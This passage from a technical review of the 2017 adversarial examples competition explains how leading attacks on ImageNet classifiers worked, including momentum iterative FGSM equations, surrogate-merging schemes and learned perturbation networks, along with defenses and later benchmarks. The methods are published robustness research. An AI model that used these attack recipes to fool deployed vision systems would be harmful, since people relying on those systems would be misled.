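Better attack methods probably account for part of the fall. Sangxia's attack fooled a related network, the Inception v3 trained with two fixed networks, on 63% of images at ε = 16, even though that network was not among its surrogates. In the original tests, the most damaging transferred attack succeeded on only 34%. But Sangxia's surrogates included two other adversarially trained networks, so the release of such models may have helped too.

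Defenders who added a step in front of the baseline lost much less. Rafael Moraes's defense, which had the track's highest worst-case score (53.6%), randomly perturbed images before feeding them to the same network. Attacks aimed at the published weights did not account for the random step, so they were oblivious attacks on the defense as a whole. Two of the top five entries also benefited from such a mismatch by placing random resizing or median filtering in front of the network.

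Tramèr and colleagues noted that defenses using ensemble adversarial training had better worst-case scores than the winning defense. The baseline used the same training, but its worst-case score was lower than that of any defense in the top five. The training may have contributed to the other defenses' results, but it could not have produced them alone.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet since 2017

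The other remedy for weak training examples is to make stronger ones with an iterative attack, as Mądry and colleagues had done on small images. Nobody had made this work on ImageNet in 2017, but it is now the usual approach. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained with three steps of projected gradient descent. The best, Swin-L, correctly labelled 62.3% of 1,000 images under white-box attack at ε = 4, and 79.7% without an attack.

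*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a higher result, 71.0% at the same limit on 5,000 images, with 83.9% on unaltered ones. The previous best in their comparison was 59.6%, apparently for the same Swin-L, so a different sample of images can shift these figures by a few points. Their largest network has about a billion parameters, and they trained it on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To limit the computation, they used two-step attacks on shrunken images for most of the training, then three-step attacks on full-sized images for a short stage. Training still took about 12 times as much computation as for the previous best. Their networks remain in use as robust image encoders, for example in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026).

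Most adversarially trained networks lose more accuracy on unaltered images than the 2017 baseline did. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 30 ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses. They averaged 73.1% on unaltered images, 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same design, and 46.7% under attack at ε = 4. The baseline lost far less accuracy, but ensemble adversarial training protected it only against attacks transferred from other networks.

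Even the best of these networks are robust only in a narrow sense. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that pairs of robust networks labeled differently, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched the human choices about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

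All of these accuracies under attack come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to Wang and colleagues, it consists of two forms of projected gradient descent, a method that searches for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack, a black-box method. Square Attack queries the network instead of using gradients, so it can expose defenses that only mask their gradients.

AutoAttack is a much stricter test than the competition was. Its gradient attacks have full access to the network under test, and an image counts as correctly labelled only if all four attacks fail on it. In the competition, a defense that failed against one attack still earned points for the same photograph against the other 144. The 2017 photographs were also easier. Without an attack, the baseline mislabelled 2.1% of the first-round images but 20.2% of ImageNet's own test images. A robust accuracy of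 71.0% today may therefore represent a much stronger defense than an average score of 95.3% did then. The modern test is milder in one respect, because it uses ε = 4, the smallest of the competition's four limits, and accuracy under a white-box attack at ε = 16 could only be lower.

A fixed set of attacks can miss a defense's weaknesses, so Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues restrict which defenses may enter *RobustBench*. A network must have usable gradients, must not solve an optimization problem while classifying, and must always give the same output for the same image. The last rule would exclude Moraes's defense and the competition's second-place entry, because both rely on randomness. The maintainers also invite adaptive attacks on the networks they list, and aim to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each.

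## The winning attack: momentum added to iterative gradient steps

TSAIL's attack scored highest of all those that pushed the baseline from first place to 56th. Both of the team's attack programs are iterative FGSM with two changes. Each step follows a running total of the gradients so far instead of the latest gradient alone, and the gradients come from several surrogate models merged into one. TSAIL borrowed the running total, called momentum, from methods for training neural networks. The attack is usually called MI-FGSM, short for momentum iterative FGSM.

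### Strong attacks that transfer badly

TSAIL tested its attack on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. Every network tested classified all of them correctly without an attack, so the attack caused every error. With ε = 16 and Inception v3 as the surrogate, FGSM fooled Inception v3 itself on 72.3% of the images and a different network, Inception v4, on 28.2%. Ten steps of iterative FGSM fooled Inception v3 on every image, but Inception v4 on only 22.8%.

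The team explained this trade-off in its part of the report by Kurakin and colleagues. FGSM relies on a single gradient, which is often inaccurate over a pixel change of 16 levels, so the altered image "underfits" the surrogate and the attack is weak even against that model. Iterative FGSM greedily follows the newest gradient at each step and can end up on a minor peak of the loss that exists only because of the surrogate's particular weights. The image then "overfits" the surrogate, much as a model can memorize its training data, and a network with different weights may have no peak there.

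FGSM transferred better than iterative FGSM in 22 of the 24 pairings of surrogate and target that the team tried. In the other two, the target was Inception v3, and iterative FGSM fooled it slightly more often than FGSM did, both with examples made on Inception v4 (35.8% against 32.7%) and with examples made on Inception-ResNet-v2 (37.8% against 32.6%).

### The algorithm

The attacker chooses the number of steps $T$ and a decay factor μ, which sets how much weight past gradients keep. The step size is $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$. The attack starts from the clean image, $x_0 = x$, with an empty running total, $g_0 = 0$, and repeats four operations $T$ times:

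1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the current image, $\nabla_x J(x_t, y)$.
2. Divide it by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all its slopes.
3. Multiply the old running total by μ and add the normalized gradient:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}$$

4. Move every colour value by α in the direction of the total's sign:

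$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Since $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/T$ add up to at most $\varepsilon$, the program never exceeds the perturbation limit. It only has to keep the pixel values between 0 and 255.

The team added the division in step 2 because it noticed that gradient size varied between iterations. With this loss, the gradient tends to be small while the network assigns the right label a high probability, and to grow as the attack takes effect. Without normalization, the running total would therefore mostly reflect the latest gradient. TSAIL reports that norms other than L1 work too.

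A gradient from $k$ steps ago has weight $\mu^k$. The method is therefore ordinary iterative FGSM when $\mu = 0$, while every past gradient counts as much as the newest when $\mu = 1$, the value TSAIL used.

Take a single colour value with ε = 12 and three steps, so that α = 4. Suppose its normalized slopes at the three steps are +0.5, −0.3 and +0.4:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
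| Normalized slope | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Running total with μ = 1 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Total change with momentum | +4 | +8 | +12 |
| Total change with plain iteration | +4 | 0 | +4 |

The second slope is negative, so plain iteration undoes its first step. With momentum, the running total stays positive, so the value continues to the limit. If μ were 0.5, the total after step 2 would be 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.05, and the value would turn back as it does without momentum.

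The example is simplified. In practice, the two attacks would have different third slopes because their images differ after step 2. Real normalized slopes are also far smaller, averaging a few millionths for an image of 299 by 299 pixels, but the attack uses only the sign of their total.

### Results with one surrogate

These are the success rates of examples made on Inception v3, with ε = 16, ten steps for the iterative attacks and μ = 1:

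| Network under attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate itself) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, trained with two fixed networks | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception v3, trained with three fixed networks | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
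| The baseline defense | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Adding momentum to iterative FGSM roughly doubled how often its adversarial examples fooled other models, without weakening the attack in the white-box setting. It also added almost nothing to the running time, because updating the accumulated gradient takes far less work than computing a new one. The three networks with ensemble adversarial training still classified most of the examples correctly.

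The team also varied ε from 1 to 40 and attacked ResNet-152 with examples from Inception v3. The success rate grew roughly in proportion to ε for all three attacks. It grew fastest with momentum, so an attacker using momentum could reach a given success rate with a less visible change.

Momentum still helps on newer networks, although by less. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared the three attacks on 1,000 images from the competition, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and again ε = 16 and ten steps. Over 13 networks and defenses, including the surrogate, FGSM succeeded on 30.3% of images, iterative FGSM on 27.7% and the momentum attack on 38.3%. Against TSAIL's guided denoiser, which won the defense track, the rates were 8.8%, 5.9% and 17.9%.

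Momentum had little or no advantage against two of the defenses in that benchmark. All three attacks scored between 39.7% and 40.6% against an adversarially trained network. Against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, FGSM did better than momentum, at 15.8% to 13.3%. One recent attack in the benchmark averaged 91.2%, and many of the newer methods still use momentum.

### Why momentum might help

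According to TSAIL, momentum steadies the direction of the steps and carries the image past poor local peaks of the surrogate's loss, so the image overfits less. The team ran three experiments on this, all with Inception v3 as the surrogate.

The first experiment raised μ, the weight on past gradients, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Success against the other networks rose, peaked near μ = 1, and then fell. Past gradients therefore help, most when weighted about equally with the current one, but the experiment doesn't explain why.

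In the second experiment, TSAIL raised the number of steps from one to ten. Iterative FGSM's transferability gradually declined, while the momentum attack's stayed high. The team took the decline as proof that iteration overfits. But the step size in these attacks is ε divided by the number of steps, so adding steps also made each one smaller.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, varied the step size and the number of steps separately. At a fixed step size, iterative FGSM transferred better with more steps, and with enough steps it transferred better than FGSM. At a fixed number of steps, larger steps improved transfer. On this evidence, the usual iterative attack transferred badly because it took too few steps for their size, which is close to the opposite of overfitting from too many iterations.

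Zhang and colleagues also found that transfer rose with the L2 norm of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Plain iteration can make the perturbation smaller. In the pixel example, it used only 4 of the 12 levels allowed because one step cancelled another. Some of momentum's gain over iterative FGSM may come simply from making larger changes within the same limit.

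The momentum attack fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of images, compared with 28.2% for FGSM. Larger perturbations cannot explain this gain, because FGSM already uses the full limit and hardly any attack can make a larger change. Momentum must therefore give directions that transfer better than those of a single gradient.

For the third experiment, TSAIL measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaged over 1,000 images, it was higher with momentum. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, because even if the gradients were all of equal length and at right angles to one another, momentum's running totals after nine and ten steps would share nine terms and so have a similarity of $\sqrt{9/10}$, or about 0.95. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the steps, but it does not show that this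 steadiness makes examples transfer. The team wrote only that it could explain the better transfer "in some sense".

A later variant of the attack gives somewhat better evidence. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) notes that the first few steps have hardly any momentum, and reports that the gradients become consistent only after several rounds. The variant takes some large steps beforehand to build up the running total. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it raised the average success rate from 38.3% to 44.7%. That fits TSAIL's account, although the variant also computes more gradients, which could explain some of the improvement.

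*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) offers a different explanation, based on interactions between the changes to different pixels. Two changes interact if their joint effect on the loss differs from the sum of their separate effects. Let $g$ be the gradient at the clean image and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which records how changing one colour value alters the slope at another. If the attack follows the gradients themselves rather than their signs, then to first order in $H$ its step number $t$ is

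$$\text{plain iteration: } \alpha\left[g + \alpha(t-1)Hg\right] \qquad \text{momentum: } \alpha\left[g + \alpha\tfrac{t-1}{2}Hg\right]$$

Averaging over all the steps so far halves the second term, which contains the interactions. For this simplified attack without signs, the paper proves that perturbations made with momentum have smaller interactions on average than those made by plain iteration. The paper's view that small interactions help transfer is compatible with TSAIL's, since $H$ is a detail of the surrogate that another network may not share. Designing attacks around this view has had limited success. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an attack that penalized interactions directly did about as well as momentum alone.

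The experiments therefore establish that momentum improves transfer, and leave the cause only partly settled.

### Merging surrogates at the logits

TSAIL's second change was to attack several surrogates as if they were one network. It merged them at their logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives each label before it converts them into probabilities. If $f_k(x)$ is the list of logits from surrogate $k$, the merged network has the logits

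$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(x)$$

where the weights $w_k$ are zero or positive and sum to 1. The attack then takes the gradient of the ordinary loss on $f$.

An attacker could also average the probabilities, or average the losses. If $p_k$ is the probability that surrogate $k$ gives the true label, the two alternatives are

$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_k w_k p_k \qquad\qquad J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_k$$

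TSAIL preferred logits because they capture the logarithmic relationships between probabilities, so that a merged network keeps the fine detail of each surrogate's output. The derivatives suggest a more concrete reason. Imagine three surrogates with equal weights and only two possible labels. The attack has already fooled the first, the second is undecided, and the third is still confident of the right answer. The share of the gradient that acts on each surrogate's logits depends on how the attacker merges them:

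| Surrogate | Probability of the true label | Merged logits | Merged probabilities | Merged losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already fooled | 1% | 33% | 4% | 66% |
| Undecided | 50% | 33% | 93% | 33% |
| Still confident | 99% | 33% | 4% | 1% |

Merging losses directs two thirds of the attack's effort at a surrogate it has already fooled and almost none at the one furthest from being fooled. Merging probabilities concentrates the effort on the undecided surrogate, while merging logits divides it among all three in proportion to their weights. The table is only a rough guide, because the effect on the pixels also depends on how steeply each network's logits respond to them. In a targeted attack, which raises the probability of a chosen label, merging losses favours the surrogates that have not yet been fooled.

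To compare the three schemes, the team took four ordinary networks, attacked three of them together, and tested the result on the fourth, the held-out network. Again ε was 16, with ten steps:

| Held-out network | FGSM, logits | Iterative FGSM, logits | Momentum, logits | Momentum, probabilities | Momentum, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
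| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Merging surrogates at the logits beat the alternatives on every held-out network, by 2.6 to 8.7 percentage points with momentum. The choice of merging scheme mattered less than using several surrogates. Against Inception v3, the iterative attack without momentum succeeded on 37.8% of images using the best single surrogate. Adding momentum raised this to 69.8%, using three surrogates instead raised it to 72.1%, and doing both raised it to 87.9%.

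Plain iteration also beat FGSM on all four held-out networks, whereas FGSM usually did better with one surrogate. An image optimized to fool three networks cannot depend on the quirks of any one of them, so using several surrogates already removes much of the problem that momentum addresses.

Defended networks were harder to fool. TSAIL repeated the test with seven networks, three of which had undergone ensemble adversarial training. It held out each of those three in turn and attacked the other six with 20 steps. On the baseline defense, momentum succeeded on 23.3% of images, plain iteration on 9.9% and FGSM on 6.4%. On the two Inception v3 versions, momentum reached 37.6% and 40.3%, about twice the rate of plain iteration. The team concluded that the most robust networks it knew of were vulnerable to black-box attacks. Still, when the attacker did not have its weights, the baseline withstood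 more than three quarters of these examples at the competition's largest perturbation limit.

### The two submissions

In the competition, TSAIL did have the weights, and it used them. Its non-targeted attack merged eight public networks:

| Surrogate | Weight |
|---|---|
| Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and a ResNet, all with ordinary training | 1/7.25 each |
| Inception v3 trained with two fixed networks | 1/7.25 |
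| Inception v3 trained with three fixed networks | 1/7.25 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 trained with two fixed networks (the baseline defense) | 1/7.25 |
| Inception v3 trained on its own adversarial examples | 0.25/7.25 |

The attack took ten steps with μ = 1, which meant computing 80 gradients per photograph across eight networks. A typical batch took 423 of the permitted 500 seconds, so there was little time for more steps. Larger steps would have taken no extra time. Zhang and colleagues saw patterns similar to those of plain iteration when they added momentum, which suggests that a step size above ε/10, with the result clipped to the limit, might have made the winning attack stronger.

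The published accounts differ on which ResNet the team used. The chapter by Kurakin and colleagues lists ResNet-101, while the team's own paper on the attack lists ResNet-152, which also appears in that paper's experiments. The ResNet was one surrogate with about 14% of the weight, so the discrepancy probably matters little to anyone trying to reproduce the result.

Momentum's contribution to the win is hard to isolate. TSAIL's experiments make it likely that its attack would have scored lower without momentum, but Sangxia's second-place attack finished only 0.48 points behind without accumulating gradients. Sangxia's attack also used several surrogates, including the baseline, but randomly transformed the images instead.

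The targeted attack was harder because images made to produce one particular label rarely transferred to other networks. TSAIL tested this with ε = 48, three times the competition's largest limit, attacking six networks and holding out a seventh. With momentum, a held-out ordinary network gave the chosen label on 11.4% to 17.6% of images, compared with 3.3% to 9.0% for plain iteration. Held-out adversarially trained networks gave it on less than 1%.

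The team therefore gave up on transfer in this track and aimed at the public networks that defenders were most likely to use. It wrote two versions:

| Perturbation limit | Surrogates and weights | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Baseline defense 2/3, ordinary Inception v3 1/3 | 40 |
| 8 and above | Baseline defense 4/11, ordinary Inception v3 4/11, three adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 1/11 each | 20 |

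Of the four limits in the final round, only ε = 4 required the first version. Weighting the baseline heavily was a good choice because more than half of the final defenses built on that network. The winning score of 40.2% depended largely on defenders' reuse of public networks, so it is little evidence of how well a targeted attack would do against an unfamiliar network.

The targeted program also used a different update rule, according to Kurakin and colleagues. It divided each gradient by its standard deviation instead of its L1 norm, rounded the running total to whole numbers, and cut these off at −2 and 2:

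$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{target})}{\mathrm{std}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{target}))}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{Clip}_{[-2,2]}(\mathrm{round}(g_{t+1}))$$

A colour value with a running total of 0.3 stays the same, one with 0.8 moves by α, and one with 1.7 or more moves by 2α. If the slopes at the first step followed a bell curve around zero, about 38% of the values would stay the same and 13% would move by 2α. The sign function would move them all by α. TSAIL said it made the change because five possible moves allow a larger search than two. The team's own paper gives the targeted attack under the competition's L∞ limit only with the L1 norm and the sign function, and neither account reports a test comparing the two rules.

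## Other leading attacks, and why targeted attacks did worse

Sangxia Huang competed alone and finished second to TSAIL in both attack tracks. TSAIL accumulated gradients from one step to the next, whereas Huang averaged them over slightly distorted copies of each photograph.

### Sangxia: averaging over distorted copies

Huang's non-targeted attack, described in the report by Kurakin and colleagues, searches for the altered image $x'$ that solves

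$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{\theta_i}\left[J\bigl(f_i(T_{\theta_i}(x')),\, g(x)\bigr)\right]$$

The $f_i$ are the $k$ surrogates, and $g(x)$ is the label that a public classifier predicts for the clean photograph. $T_\theta$ is a projective transformation, which distorts a flat picture as if a camera were viewing it from an angle. It has eight parameters, θ, and includes rotation and stretching as special cases. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over small random distortions.

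A perturbation that depends on how the pixels line up with one network's filters may stop working when the image tilts slightly. Maximizing the average loss favours perturbations that still work after the tilt, and Huang expected these to transfer better. The program first added random noise to the image, as Tramèr and colleagues had done. Because the exact average loss is hard to compute, it then averaged the gradients for a few random distortions and moved each colour value along the sign of that average.

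Huang noticed that undefended networks were usually fooled within three or four steps, while adversarially trained ones took longer. Keeping the fooled networks in the later steps helped little, so Huang gave each step its own size and list of surrogates, chosen in advance by trial and error on the development photographs. This probably also offset a weakness of averaging losses in a non-targeted attack, where most of the effort goes to surrogates that are already fooled.

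Huang tested the attack at ε = 16 on 18,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly:

| Network | Used as a surrogate? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Yes | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 92.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Yes | 92.3% |
| The baseline defense | Yes | 87.4% |
| Inception v3, trained on its own adversarial examples | Yes | 83.7% |
| Inception v4 | No | 91.7% |
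| Inception v3, trained with two fixed networks | No | 62.8% |
| Inception v3, trained with three fixed networks | No | 58.1% |

Huang's attack did about as well on the unfamiliar Inception v4 as on its own surrogates. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) reports that TSAIL's momentum attack nearly always fooled its surrogates, but fooled the two Inception v3 versions at the bottom of the table only about 40% of the time when it had no access to them. The two tests are not quite comparable, because they used different surrogates and some of the errors in Huang's test would have occurred without an attack. Only Inception v3 had to classify the original images correctly in that test. Still, the results fit the final round, where Huang's attack had the highest worst-case score.

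### iwiwi: a network that draws the perturbation

Takuya Akiba, Seiya Tokui and Motoki Abe of Preferred Networks, competing as iwiwi, moved most of the computation to before the contest. They trained a neural network $a$, with weights $\theta_a$, to produce the perturbation directly:

$$x' = \mathrm{Clip}_{[0,255]}\bigl(x + a(x;\theta_a)\bigr)$$

The network is fully convolutional: its layers apply small filters across the whole image, so its output can match the image's height and width. In each round of training, the attack network altered an image and a fixed classifier labelled the result. The program then backpropagated the gradient of the classifier's loss through the altered image into the attack network, and adjusted $\theta_a$ to raise the loss. Baluja and Fischer had proposed a similar method earlier in 2017, but they only penalized large changes, whereas iwiwi imposed a hard limit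 on their size.

The team added three refinements:

- **Eight classifiers.** The attack network learned to raise the sum of the losses of eight public networks. Four had ordinary training and four had adversarial training, including the baseline defense.
- **A separate output for each limit.** Scaling one output to fit ε would have given the network no way to adapt the pattern to the limit. Instead it produced 13 perturbations at once, one for each whole number from 4 to 16, and the program used the one it needed.
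- **Gradients as input.** Along with the photograph, the network received the gradient of the baseline's loss, which already indicates useful directions of change.

Training ran on 128 graphics processors, according to Preferred Networks. The attack network was so large that each processor could handle only a few images at a time, and different processors worked with different classifiers.

With the training done in advance, the program needed only 76 seconds for a typical batch. Preferred Networks attributes the speed to running the network forward without computing gradients, but the third refinement does require a gradient from the baseline, which users of iwiwi's code release, *nips17 adversarial attack*, have to download for this purpose. One gradient per photograph is still far less work than the 80 that TSAIL's attack computed.

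The perturbations also looked unusual, cancelling fine textures such as a panda's fur and adding patterns that resembled the outlines of jigsaw pieces. "Jigsaw puzzle" is an ImageNet label, and many classifiers gave it to the altered images. This label emerged without the team choosing it, because they had trained the network only to cause errors.

Sharma and colleagues later measured how much the attack relied on this label. Against a trained attack network of this kind, apparently iwiwi's own, a defense classified 23.8% of the images correctly. When they changed the defense to give its second choice whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle", accuracy rose to 42.0%, with no loss on clean images or against two other attacks. The original defense had therefore ranked the right label second, behind "jigsaw puzzle", on at least 18% of the attacked images.

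The same researchers doubled the network's perturbations to ε = 32, the limit in the 2018 contest, and fooled TSAIL's winning defense on all 1,000 development photographs. TSAIL's non-targeted attack, cut to seven steps to meet the 2018 time limit, fooled the same defense on 69.9%. Both results lie outside the 2017 limits, but they support the PageRank-like ranking that placed iwiwi's attack first against strong defenses.

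### FatFingers: merging losses for a targeted attack

The four members of FatFingers came third in the targeted track with an iterative attack on several surrogates. Their main choice was to merge the surrogates' losses instead of their probabilities. With $p_i$ now standing for the probability that surrogate $i$ gives the target label, the two losses that a targeted attack could lower are related as follows:

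$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\right) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p_i = J_{\text{loss}}$$

By Jensen's inequality, $J_{\text{loss}}$ is an upper bound on $J_{\text{prob}}$. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, and the minus sign reverses the order. An attack that pushes $J_{\text{loss}}$ close to zero must therefore push $J_{\text{prob}}$ close to zero too. FatFingers preferred $J_{\text{loss}}$ because it is a sum with a separate term for each surrogate, while $J_{\text{prob}}$ combines the surrogates inside one logarithm, which makes it harder to optimize.

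Suppose one of two surrogates gives the target label a probability of 99%, while the other gives it 0.01%. If the attack raises the second to 1%, $J_{\text{prob}}$ falls only from 0.70 to 0.69, but $J_{\text{loss}}$ falls from 4.61 to 2.31. Early progress on a surrogate that is hard to fool therefore changes the objective much more when the attack merges losses than when it merges probabilities. In the team's tests, targeted attacks that merged losses did better than those that merged probabilities after the same number of steps.

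Dong and colleagues found that merging losses was the weakest of three schemes in most of their tests, but those tests used non-targeted attacks, which raise the loss instead of lowering it. Raising an upper bound on a quantity does not necessarily raise the quantity itself, so the two findings are compatible. FatFingers did not report a comparison with TSAIL's method of merging logits.

The team also found that the number of steps mattered more than any other setting, and that adversarially trained networks needed many more steps than ordinary ones. It therefore added a switch $\delta_{tk}$ for surrogate $k$ at step $t$, which is 1 if the surrogate takes part and 0 if it does not:

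$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \delta_{tk}\, \nabla_x J_k(x_t, y_{target})\right)\right\}$$

The program could either give each surrogate a fixed number of steps, much as Huang did, or drop a surrogate once its loss was small enough. Dropping a surrogate with a small loss barely changes the sum and leaves time for more steps on the others.

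### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

The best targeted attack scored 40.2% and the best non-targeted attack 78.2%, and every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero.

In its own tests, FatFingers made targeted examples on ten networks, one at a time, and tried them on other networks. The examples usually produced the target label on the network they were made on, even when that network had been adversarially trained. On other networks, they lowered accuracy but almost never produced the target label.

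Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) had reported the same gap in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, which tested five undefended networks on 100 photographs. Non-targeted examples made on one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted examples produced the chosen label on another network at most 4% of the time, even though the attacks changed a typical colour value by about 23 levels, more than the competition allowed.

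To see how the networks divide up the space of possible images, they also mapped each network's labels on a plane through one photograph, of an anemone fish. One direction of the plane followed a network's gradient and the other was random. The correctly labeled region had nearly the same outline for all five networks, but farther from the photograph the wrong labels differed between networks. Each network gave at most 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels across the plane. A non-targeted attack only has to cross the shared outline, while a targeted attack must reach one particular region beyond it, which may be elsewhere or much smaller on another network. One photograph can't prove this explanation, but the transfer rates are consistent with it.

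Using several surrogates helps targeted attacks transfer. When Liu and colleagues attacked four of their five networks together, the fifth gave the target label on 11% to 46% of the images, with changes averaging about 30 levels. Adversarial training removed most of this benefit in tests by Dong and colleagues, where held-out networks trained that way almost never gave the target label.

iwiwi's attack suggests another reason for the gap. An attacker who can accept any wrong label is free to settle on one that is easy to produce on many networks at once, such as "jigsaw puzzle". In the targeted track, the organizers had already chosen the label.

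Methods that improved non-targeted transfer also tended to weaken targeted attacks. When Huang added random distortions to the targeted attack, success fell sharply even on the surrogates, which usually gave a wrong label other than the target. Huang removed the distortions and concluded that the targeted attack did not transfer well. toshi-k smoothed the gradients across neighbouring pixels in both tracks. The smoothing did not hurt the non-targeted attack, which came fifth, but sometimes weakened the targeted one, which came ninth. According to toshi-k, the non-targeted task is easy enough to leave room for such additions.

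### What the time limit cost

The time limit explains some of this difficulty. Sharma and colleagues ran TSAIL's targeted attack on the 1,000 development photographs at ε = 32, in its original form and with random resizing and padding of the image before each gradient. The table shows how often each network or defense gave the target label. NASNet is an ordinary network that was not among the surrogates:

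| Network or defense | Original, 10 steps | Original, 1,000 steps | With resizing, 10 steps | With resizing, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (surrogate) | 99.7% | 100% | 73.5% | 100% |
| The baseline defense (surrogate) | 87.4% | 96.4% | 17.9% | 91.7% |
| NASNet | 0.12% | 0.52% | 0.86% | 71.5% |
| TSAIL's defense | 0% | 0% | 0.05% | 68.9% |
| iyswim's defense | 0.05% | 0.84% | 17.6% | 90.5% |

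Extra steps without resizing and resizing with only ten steps both achieved almost nothing on unfamiliar networks. Together, extra steps and resizing produced the chosen label on NASNet 71.5% of the time. The last row is less informative about transfer because iyswim's defense uses the same kind of resizing, so the attack was in effect designed for it. Scaling up from TSAIL's 392 seconds for a typical batch suggests that 1,000 steps would have taken around five hours, while the rules allowed 500 seconds.

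Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) similarly found in *On Success and Simplicity* that non-targeted attacks levelled off quickly, but targeted ones kept improving well beyond the 20 or fewer steps that researchers typically used. Random resizing and padding brought a large gain, while momentum alone made little difference.

They also traced part of the problem to the usual loss, $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the target label. Its slope with respect to the target label's logit $z_t$ is $p_t - 1$, which shrinks toward zero as the surrogate becomes confident in the target. Lowering $-z_t$ instead keeps the slope at −1, and it improved transfer considerably. The new loss also changes the direction of the attack's steps, because it ignores the logits of all other labels. Shrinkage alone does not fully explain the improvement, since an attack that uses only the gradient's sign takes equally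 large steps however small the gradient is. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* points to a different shortcoming, which is that moving the image toward the target label is not enough unless it also moves away from the true one.

Smoothing the gradients worked even within a tight time limit. With ten steps at ε = 32, Sharma and colleagues produced the target label 29.6% of the time on NASNet and 62.9% on TSAIL's defense, while success on the baseline fell only from 87.4% to 82.4%. They could not explain why smoothing worked so well. It may have helped toshi-k less in 2017 because the perturbation limit was smaller.

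### How much of the 40.2% came from public networks

TSAIL's attack relied on public surrogate models. The first column of the table shows that, even at twice the competition's largest limit, it nearly always succeeded against those models and almost never against any others.

TSAIL's targeted attack earned 211,161 points in the final round, or 40.2% of the maximum against the 105 defenses that apparently counted. It would have earned about the same score by producing the target label every time on 42 of those defenses and never on the rest. That many vulnerable defenses is plausible, since more than half of the final defenses built on the baseline. If 52 defenses had used none of TSAIL's surrogates and the attack had still succeeded on 5% of their images, which is generous given the table, they would have contributed only 2.5 of the 40.2 percentage points. More than 90% of the score therefore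 probably came from defenses built on public networks that TSAIL also had. This is an inference, because Kurakin and colleagues report each attack's total but not its results against individual defenses.

The organizers' sample targeted attack scored 20.0%, half as much as the winner, although it used only the ordinary Inception v3, according to Sharma and colleagues. Targeted examples made on one network rarely transfer to others, so about a fifth of the defenses may have run Inception v3 with little or no protection.

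Non-targeted attackers benefited from the same public networks, but they could also fool defenses that used other networks. This probably explains most of the 38-point gap between the two winning scores.

A defense built on a public network could still resist targeted attacks. In the ten-step test, iyswim added random resizing and padding in front of the baseline, which cut the success rate of TSAIL's targeted attack from 87.4% to 0.05%.

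## The winning defense: a denoiser guided by the classifier

TSAIL won the defense track by placing a second network, the guided denoiser, in front of each of its classifiers. The denoiser altered every photograph before the classifier labelled it. TSAIL trained it to restore the classifier's response to the clean photograph, regardless of how the pixels changed. Liao and colleagues chose this goal after a more conventional denoiser, trained to restore the pixels themselves, gave almost no protection in their hardest test.

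### How a small residue grows

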